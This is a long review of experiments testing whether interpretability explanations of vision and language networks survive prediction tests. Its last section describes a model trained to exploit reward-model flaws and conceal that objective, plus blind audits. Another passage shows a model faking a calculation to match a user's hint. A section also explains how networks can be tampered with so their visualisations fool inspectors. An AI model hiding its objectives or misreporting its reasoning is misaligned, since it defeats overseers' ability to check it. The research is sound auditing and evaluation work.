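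It is unknown whether the habit improves researchers' predictions or their discrimination. The argument for it comes from Kahneman and Klein's second condition, not from an experiment on researchers. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares interpretability researchers' confidence in their own explanations with their success on held-out tests. The closest evidence comes from data scientists reading charts and graduates explaining their old subjects, and neither group was predicting the behavior of a network they had spent months studying.

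## Can people predict what a single unit in a vision network responds to?

Researchers who study vision networks often explain a unit with a picture of what activates it most. From 2020 onwards, a group based in Tübingen ran a series of experiments on whether such pictures help people predict the unit's behaviour. Some participants worked with neural networks, but not on the units tested.

In these networks a unit is usually a channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Its activation for the image is the average over all positions.

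### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation produces an image that excites one unit as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

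The gradient lists the calculated effect for each pixel. The finished image might be a mass of feathers or a pattern of dogs' eyes.

These synthetic pictures give viewers a strong sense that they understand a unit because they seem to isolate what it responds to. Photographs that strongly activate a feather detector mostly show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the sky behind them. A synthetic picture of only feathers seems to rule out the beaks and the sky.

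But the picture also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. Plain optimisation tends to produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make the result look more natural. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports that pictures made with Chris Olah and colleagues' popular 2017 method excited units about ten times as strongly as the most exciting photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation at the level of excitation that photographs reach, the pictures showed hardly anything meaningful.

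### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could use reference images to predict what excites a unit in InceptionV1, a vision network. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that suppressed it. These were either feature visualisations or photographs. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs excited the unit more.

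The researchers made the choice as easy as they could. One of the two new photographs was among the 20, out of 50,000, that activated the unit least, and the other was among the 110 that activated it most.

| Correct choices (guessing: 50%) | Feature visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 18 reference images | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 18 reference images | 72% | 91% |
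| Second experiment, one exciting image only | 65% | 73% |

Without any reference images, people in the first experiment answered correctly close to 50% of the time, so the feature visualisations helped. But photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. The test also used photographs, which might have given them an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images, and that feature visualisations are supposed to show this more precisely.

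People rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 3. When they chose correctly, they were highly confident much more often with photographs than with feature visualisations, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs did help people more, so their confidence was higher with the more useful kind of image.

The second experiment compared 10 experts, who knew or had worked with this type of network, with 13 lay people and found no significant difference in accuracy. This suggests that the task doesn't require general familiarity with neural networks. But an experiment this small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so this one could have missed a sizeable expert advantage. The experts hadn't studied these particular units, so the result doesn't show how much months of work on one network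 would help.

Borowski and colleagues also tested researchers' judgment about which units are easy to understand. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked for being interpretable, mostly by Olah and colleagues, and the rest were chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was significant only in the combined results for both kinds of reference image. So units that researchers find interpretable may be slightly easier for other people to predict, although nine units are too few to estimate how much easier.

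For three of the hand-picked units, participants separately rated how intuitive feature visualisations were as explanations of photographs. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged close to neutral. For some units, the researchers write that they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and could not tell how people had done it. Correct predictions of this kind don't show that anyone could say what the unit detects.

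### Covering part of a photograph

If a feature visualisation isolates the cause of a unit's activation, it should help people predict what happens when someone removes that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered a different part of each with a grey or coloured square. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

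The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five conditions. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images and about 67% with feature visualisations. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Feature visualisations therefore improved accuracy, but had no clear advantage over simpler aids.

Even the seven points may overstate how much people learned about the units. Someone who knew nothing about a unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, or by always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer patch.

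Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores. The first two authors also took the test, and they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, even though they had designed the task. But they are only two people, and the square limits what the test can show. If a unit responds to a dog's eye, a square big enough to hide the eye also hides much of the face, so someone who wrongly thinks the unit responds to faces could make the same choice.

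### Nine networks of different sizes

Larger networks might have units that are easier to understand. In a small network, one unit may have to respond to several unrelated things, while a larger network could have a separate unit for each. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this using the task of choosing between two photographs. It compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

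The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks. The data cover 767 units, chosen at random from randomly chosen layers. They did not make feature visualisations for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they knew of no well-founded way to make them.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's scores did not depend on it. With feature visualisations, people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks. None of the networks was easier to predict than InceptionV1, and the newest ones seemed slightly harder.

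The study is better at ruling out large benefits of scale than small ones. The researchers chose the number of units on the basis that a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks would matter in practice. With 84 units per network and as much variation as in their pilot study, the margin of error on such a difference is about 4.5 points either way. The networks also differ in more than size. A network trained on a million labelled images differs from one trained on 400 million captioned images in both the amount of data and what it learns to do.

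People scored 80% when the two new photographs came from the extremes of the whole collection, but they did worse when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme photographs. In the first of these harder tests, the more exciting photograph was at the 99th percentile, so it still excited the unit more than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to 50% with feature visualisations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers used only photographs as references. High accuracy on a unit in the easy test did not reliably carry over to the harder ones.

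Some decline was inevitable because the two photographs now differed less in how strongly they activated the unit. The harder test would also be unfair if units responded to one thing at their highest activations and something else at lower ones. The researchers looked at the distribution of activations for 15 units and found a single smooth hump in each, with no separate peak at the high end. But a unit could respond most to dogs' faces and somewhat less to cats' without producing two humps. If so, the poor scores reflect a real gap in people's understanding, because someone who has seen only the dogs knows little about how the unit responds to most photographs.

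### Confidence and correct answers

In the same study, Zimmermann and colleagues also compared answers given with the highest of three confidence ratings to those given with the lowest. This comparison measures discrimination, or whether people were more often right when they felt surer. The confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when the references were photographs, but for at most two of the seven when they were feature visualisations.

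The crowd workers' confidence was somewhat related to whether they answered correctly when they saw photographs, but hardly at all when they saw feature visualisations, the pictures researchers make to explain units. This may be partly because accuracy was lower with feature visualisations, so more of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The comparison pools everyone's responses, so it can't show whether people knew which of their own answers were doubtful.

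Participants saw the correct answer after every choice. This feedback could teach them how to do the task, but not much about a particular unit, because nobody saw the same unit twice. The weak link between confidence and accuracy was therefore found in crowd workers who were seeing each unit for the first time.

### Automated scores and newer tests

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automated score that correlates well with people's results. According to the project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the ranking of the nine networks.

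An automated score makes it possible to examine every unit, but it has the same limits as the test it is modeled on. If people can score 80% on extreme photographs and still fail on ordinary ones, a program that matches their 80% won't detect that failure. Researchers who train networks to improve the score should therefore also test people on less extreme photographs.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which 174 people predicted units in the output layers of three networks. Units in a vision transformer were harder to predict than units in two older convolutional networks, the same type of network as InceptionV1. People were not clearly more accurate with visualisations made using Olah's method than with no visualisation. The type of visualisation did affect accuracy, so any benefit probably came from MACO, the newer method in the experiment.

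*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses computed measures of how clear and consistent a unit's example images look to people. Vision transformers usually scored low, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Among convolutional networks, then, the larger and more accurate ones seemed easier to interpret. This doesn't directly contradict the results from the nine networks, because example images can look clear without helping people predict how the unit responds to a new photograph.

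The same distinction matters for new visualisation methods. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of synthetic images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept. The raters preferred the new method, without knowing which method had made which images. They also described what the images had in common, so the researchers could check whether the raters agreed. But raters could agree that a set of images shows feathers even if the network responds to something else in photographs.

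*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes two criticisms of the earlier comparisons of networks. One is that people can get the right answer by elimination. Suppose the images that suppress a unit are all plain skies, and one of the two new photographs is a plain sky. A participant can reject it without knowing what excites the unit. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments said they had done this. Elimination may succeed more often for some networks than for others, so participants who score 80% on two networks may not understand their units equally well.

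The other criticism is that the comparisons only tested single units. A network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, which is called superposition. A single unit may then respond to an odd mixture of things, even if the features would make sense to people. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes each feature has its own unit. They argue that the assumption can't be entirely wrong because people did better than chance, but this doesn't rule out other arrangements.

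The tests therefore provide no evidence that enlarging an image network makes its single units much easier to predict. They don't show whether larger networks are harder to understand when researchers look for features spread over many units. They also don't show how units combine to produce an answer, or whether the same would be true of language models, which are far larger than any of the nine networks.

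### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be completely wrong about how a unit responds to photographs. They started with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and built a deceptive version of it:

1. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images that appear during feature visualisation. It was right 99.5% of the time on images it had not seen.
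2. They added a new unit that copies the feather unit whenever the classifier detects a photograph.
3. When the classifier detects a synthetic image, the new unit copies a different unit, one that responds to doughnuts.

Visualisations of the new unit show doughnuts, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers could manipulate the visualisations of every unit in the last layer this way, and could even make them show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated all of them, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

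Their second method needs no classifier. Feature visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers could add parts to a network that stay inactive for every photograph and switch on only at those extreme activations. When they did this to another network, ResNet-50, all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

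A tampered network shows that feature visualisations can mislead, but not how often they mislead in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such tampering "may rarely be plausible" and present it mainly as a proof of concept. They therefore looked for a similar problem in an unaltered InceptionV1.

For each category in the network's output, researchers compared how earlier layers responded to photographs of that category and to its feature visualisation. If the visualisation for cats shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, responses to the visualisation were only about as similar to responses to the category's photographs as responses to photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

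Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better with feature visualisations than without them, so the pictures carry some information about how units respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images is too strong if it means that they carry none. A visualisation could show roughly the right object and still activate earlier layers in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues also studied units in the last layer, while Borowski and colleagues studied units in earlier layers.

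Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualisation can't guarantee good predictions about an unknown unit. At best it finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and many functions share the same extremes. For example, two units could each take a single input *x* between 0 and 1, one with activation *x* and the other with activation *x*^20. Their visualisations would be identical, because both activations are lowest at 0 and highest at 1. But at *x* = 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is only 0.12.

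Someone who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation can never be wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisations can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Enough extra knowledge about the unit can remove this limit. For example, if the unit has one input and its graph is known to be a straight line, the two extremes determine its activation for every input in between.

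This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how far off people usually are. It fits the experiments with harder photographs, where people who had seen only the extremes predicted poorly for less extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm an explanation. They also recommend always combining it with other methods, such as looking at photographs.

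Researchers could find out how often ordinary visualisations mislead people by testing randomly chosen units and looking for those on which people predict less accurately with the pictures than without them. If people are right half the time without pictures, and a unit's pictures lower their accuracy to 35%, it would take about 85 predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The study of nine networks planned 30 predictions per unit in each condition, which is enough to compare averages between networks but not to identify most of the misleading pictures.

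## Do convincing accounts of a language model's internals pass prediction tests?

In the experiments on vision networks, people predicted the behaviour of units they had just seen for the first time. Researchers who study language models make larger claims, about parts they have examined closely and how those parts work together to produce an answer. They seldom rate their confidence before a test, but several times they or their critics have checked a published account that looked convincing. They did this by trying it on new text, by changing the network, or by comparing it with an answer that somebody had hidden.

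### A neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines whether single neurons, the units of a language model, have meanings in BERT that people can recognize. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron's activation. The researchers picked a neuron, sorted a large collection of sentences by its activation and read those with the highest activations.

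Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret from 164,246 Quora questions, because the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of particular songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated the same neuron began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a sample of sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. The apparent meaning of many other neurons also changed with the dataset.

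The patterns were not simply imaginary. Annotators read sentences in sets of ten, without knowing how anyone had chosen them:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 20 of 25 sets (80%) |
| Highest score on a random mixture of all the neurons | 27 of 33 sets (82%) |
| At random | 4 of 29 sets (14%) |

Sorting sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron produced sets of similar sentences, but sorting by random mixtures of neurons worked just as well. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

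The cause is looking only at the top examples. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences with the highest activation are often close neighbours that have other things in common. For example, suppose latitude were the activation and towns were the sentences. The northernmost towns in France are near Dunkirk, and many have Flemish names, while the northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps, where most people speak German. Someone who saw only the French list might conclude that latitude measures how Flemish a town is. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that their collections of text similarly occupied different regions of BERT's space, so the top examples in each collection come from a different group of neighbours.

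Some of BERT's neurons do mean something. The researchers divided each of four text collections into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each fifth. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's count as activation increased, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none.

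Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 patterns in 40 sets.

This is a rare record of researchers' own impressions failing a test. In pilot work on a single collection of text, many neurons had seemed to have clear meanings. The researchers discovered the problem by trying another collection, and they recommend that everyone do the same. The result is not evidence against an impression that has already held up on several kinds of text.

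### Explanations that GPT-4 wrote and scored

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the human reader with GPT-4. They produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "names of places".
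2. GPT-4 reads the explanation and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation for each word or piece of a word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Here is an invented example of the score, for the explanation "names of places":

| | flew | from | Canada | to | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
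| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.79, even though the neuron barely responds to Paris. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations.

This is forward simulation applied to a neuron, with a language model in place of the person. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI warned that even these explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

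*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the high-scoring explanations. Bills and colleagues had based each score on ten passages, five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues suspected that this choice of passages left many errors undetected.

Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron activates only for 2000. The five most active passages all mention 2000, so the explanation fits them. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is

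1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

The explanation will almost always get an excellent score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for both kinds of error directly. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large collection of text for cases where the neuron activated and checked whether those cases fitted the explanation.

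On average, a neuron activated for 64% of the things its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the things that activated the neuron. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated for Wednesday in one sentence but not for Thursday in another. One labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated for 1959 but not for 2003.

These explanations still carry considerable information. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons, a combined measure of the two percentages fell from 0.56 to zero. The test was strict, since it counted any activation above zero, while the original score gave more weight to strong activations. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure. But all 300 had scored at least 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, so the original score may still be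 useful.

A vague explanation can also feel clearer than it is. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A reader may accept this explanation without deciding whether it covers mozzarella, lasagne or both, but would have to decide before using it to make predictions.

### Does the model use what the neuron detects?

A neuron could respond to years without affecting how the model answers questions about them. To test for this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They then replaced the activations of certain neurons with the values those neurons had for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from those neurons, it should now answer 2001.

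In most of these tests, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as the same number chosen at random. The exception was neurons labelled as responding to numbers, which did somewhat better. Neurons whose measured activations tracked the relevant words did far better still. The network therefore contained neurons that affected the answers, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to finding them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain.

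An intervention like this can succeed for a misleading reason, even though predicting what a change will do and then making it looks like the best possible check. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied interventions on a direction (a weighted mixture of many neurons) instead of on whole neurons.

A made-up network with two quantities, A and B, shows the problem. A differs between two sentences, but nothing later in the network uses it. B strongly affects the output, but it is always 0 in normal use. A researcher swaps in values from the other sentence:

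| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Other sentence | 4 | 0 |
| Original, after swapping only A | 4 | 0 |
| Original, after swapping only B | 0 | 0 |
| Original, after swapping along the diagonal between A and B | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal gives A and B equal weight. The two sentences are 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 apart along it, and moving the original sentence that far raises both A and B by 2. The output changes because B, which normally does nothing, is no longer 0. The network stores the difference between the sentences in A, which it doesn't use, but the swap makes it look as if the researcher has found where the network both stores the difference and uses it.

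Makelov and colleagues reported this effect in GPT-2 Small. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They did not reject the method, and described a case on the same task where earlier work on how the model completes these sentences guided the method to a direction the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the test of GPT-4's explanations, replied in 2024. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was so broad that it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

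The two sides disagree about how to define the problem and how often it occurs. The example with A and B is simple arithmetic, and the reply does not refute it. A researcher who correctly predicts the effect of such a swap has shown that she can steer the model. To show that she knows how the unaltered model works, she also needs evidence that the quantity she changes varies and affects the output in ordinary use.

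### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

For any piece of text, most of the strengths are zero. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers usually name it by reading the passages where its strength is highest. These names often seem much clearer than the names given to neurons.

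In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave language models random weights, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had another language model explain and score the features. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for models trained on text.

A sparse autoencoder can find explainable features even in a network with random weights, because the text itself has structure. Such a network turns the same word into similar numbers each time it appears, so the autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday". The explanation "the word Tuesday" is then correct and will predict the feature's activation on new text quite well, even though the network can't do anything useful.

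The result makes a high average score weaker evidence that researchers have found what a model learned. A saliency map that traces a dog's outline regardless of what the network does has the same problem.

Despite this result, features found in trained models could still be meaningful and differ from those in random networks. A feature that responds to sarcasm in several languages would be much harder to get from random weights than one that responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random networks and measuring how abstract their features are. Researchers can also change a feature and see whether the model's answers change as the feature's name suggests. This test doesn't work on a random network because its answers aren't sensible to begin with.

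### Insight for about a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used interventions of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features approximate what the original's neurons compute. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph of the active features, removed the less important parts, named the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.

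The researchers report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely. This fairly modest figure measures felt understanding, because it rests on their own judgment of when a graph was informative.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It adds that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs are built from a replacement model that only imperfectly reproduces the original, and they don't explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on.

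One successful case was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. The researchers checked this in the original model:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals.
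- When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The last result would be especially hard to explain if the features had nothing to do with states, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the right state.

Another test examined a feature in a context very different from the one where the researchers had found it. In the sum 36 + 59, the feature seemed to combine a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The model apparently worked out the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from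 9 + 9 = 18.

The model's own account of its arithmetic did worse. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph showed one route estimating the sum while another found its last digit.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) objects that simplified stand-ins for a model introduce abstractions that people then mistake for the model's own. Attribution graphs are open to this objection because researchers chose the name "Texas" and decided which features to put under it. The switch to Sacramento shows that the group has roughly the effect its name suggests. It can't show that the model treats those features as a group, or that another researcher would have grouped them the same way.

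Pafla and colleagues contrast language models with a clinic's scoring rule for chest pain. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin, and 0.5 for being over 65. Patients with at least 2 points see a specialist sooner. A nurse who knows the rule can predict that a patient on 1.5 points will see a specialist sooner if the troponin result comes back high. No attribution graph lets anyone predict an open-ended conversation that exactly, though a researcher may not need to do so to be right about a particular step in the model's computation.

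Some of the interventions are also stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their method guarantees some of the effects on features, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, for example, they had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. Makelov and colleagues' warning applies here, because an intervention that strong might produce the expected word through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

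Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and EleutherAI.

Formal tests of similar accounts have had mixed results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examines six published circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that are supposed to produce a particular behaviour. It tests whether each circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. Circuits that people had deliberately built into a model met these criteria, which shows that a correct account can pass the tests, but those that researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

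Neither laboratory behind these studies claimed to understand its models well. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that understanding of how language models work internally was "still very limited", and Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the mechanisms are mostly unknown. An individual researcher may still be far too sure of her account of a circuit, but these statements count against the idea that the field as a whole claims to understand large models.

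### Predictions made before the result

Lindsey and colleagues chose which cases to publish and call them a biased sample, so their successes can't show how often a satisfying graph leads to a correct prediction. To limit hindsight, they fixed the names and groupings of the features before measuring the effects of an intervention.

The researchers also record one expectation that their method showed to be wrong. The model had completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". They expected to find that it chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written a word of that line.

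If the new account is right and the model plans the rhyme at the line break, putting a different word there should change the ending. The researchers tested this prediction with "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. A random sample is better evidence than a chosen example, and it also reveals failures. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their replacement model misses some of the features.

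In another case, the researchers left the model's internals unchanged and predicted how it would respond to new inputs. They asked it to work out five times the cosine of 23423 and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a calculation of the cosine. If so, changing the suggested answer should change the model's working, and it consistently did. On an easier problem, where the graph showed the model actually computing the square root of 64, it reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

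These forecasts came true, but how much the graphs contributed is unclear. Someone who had read only the conversation might have suspected that the model was working backwards and made the same forecast. Lindsey and colleagues say they began with a clear guess about what they would find. Studies of explanations for users compare predictions made with and without the explanation, and the same comparison would help here. One group of researchers would see the prompts and the graphs, another would see only the prompts, and both would write down their predictions and their confidence before anybody ran the model.

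That design would also show whether researchers predict more accurately from graphs they find satisfying. They could draw graphs for 100 randomly chosen prompts, mark the satisfying ones, and then predict the result of one intervention for each prompt. If they found a quarter of the graphs satisfying, and were right on 80% of those and 50% of the rest, their satisfaction with a graph would be evidence that their prediction from it was correct.

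### A model with a hidden objective

Most accounts of a model's internals can't be checked against a known answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case where the answer was known by training a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that they had described but never rewarded it for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

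Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Anthropic (2025) presented the exercise as practice for real audits. Three teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders.

A team can't succeed in this game just by producing an explanation that the team finds satisfying, because the organizers know what they trained the model to do. The result is good evidence that researchers with the right tools and access can find something true and unexpected about a language model.

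The result is much weaker evidence about which tools led to the teams' success. The three successful teams could study the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Training data that discusses the flaws of reward models is a strong clue by itself. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the one with less access.

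Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model when they already knew its objective. They found a feature for the flaws of reward models that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversational format. The model tended to add a verse about its own poem. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

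A question about law schools gave a similar result. In 50 samples, the model ended its answer by urging the user to call emergency services 42% of the time and to vote 56% of the time. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

The account explained another habit less well. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence came from other features, including some for herbs, rather than from the features for pleasing reward models. Training had apparently also taught the model directly to add chocolate to recipes. Suppressing the features for pleasing reward models still changed its answer to "vegetables", so an intervention alone could have hidden how weak their influence was.

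These checks confirm that the features affect the behaviour, but they don't show that the researchers would have picked out those features without knowing the secret, as the blind teams had to.

The original auditing game used one model and four teams, which is too few to show how well such methods work in general. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model so that other researchers could test their methods on it. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools, some of which examine or change the model's internals while others only vary the prompts. Researchers can compare the agent's success across tools to measure how much each one adds, which they could not do with the original game. The agent's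 results can't show whether human researchers know when they have found the right answer. To test that, teams would have to state how confident they are in their account before the organizers reveal the hidden behaviour.
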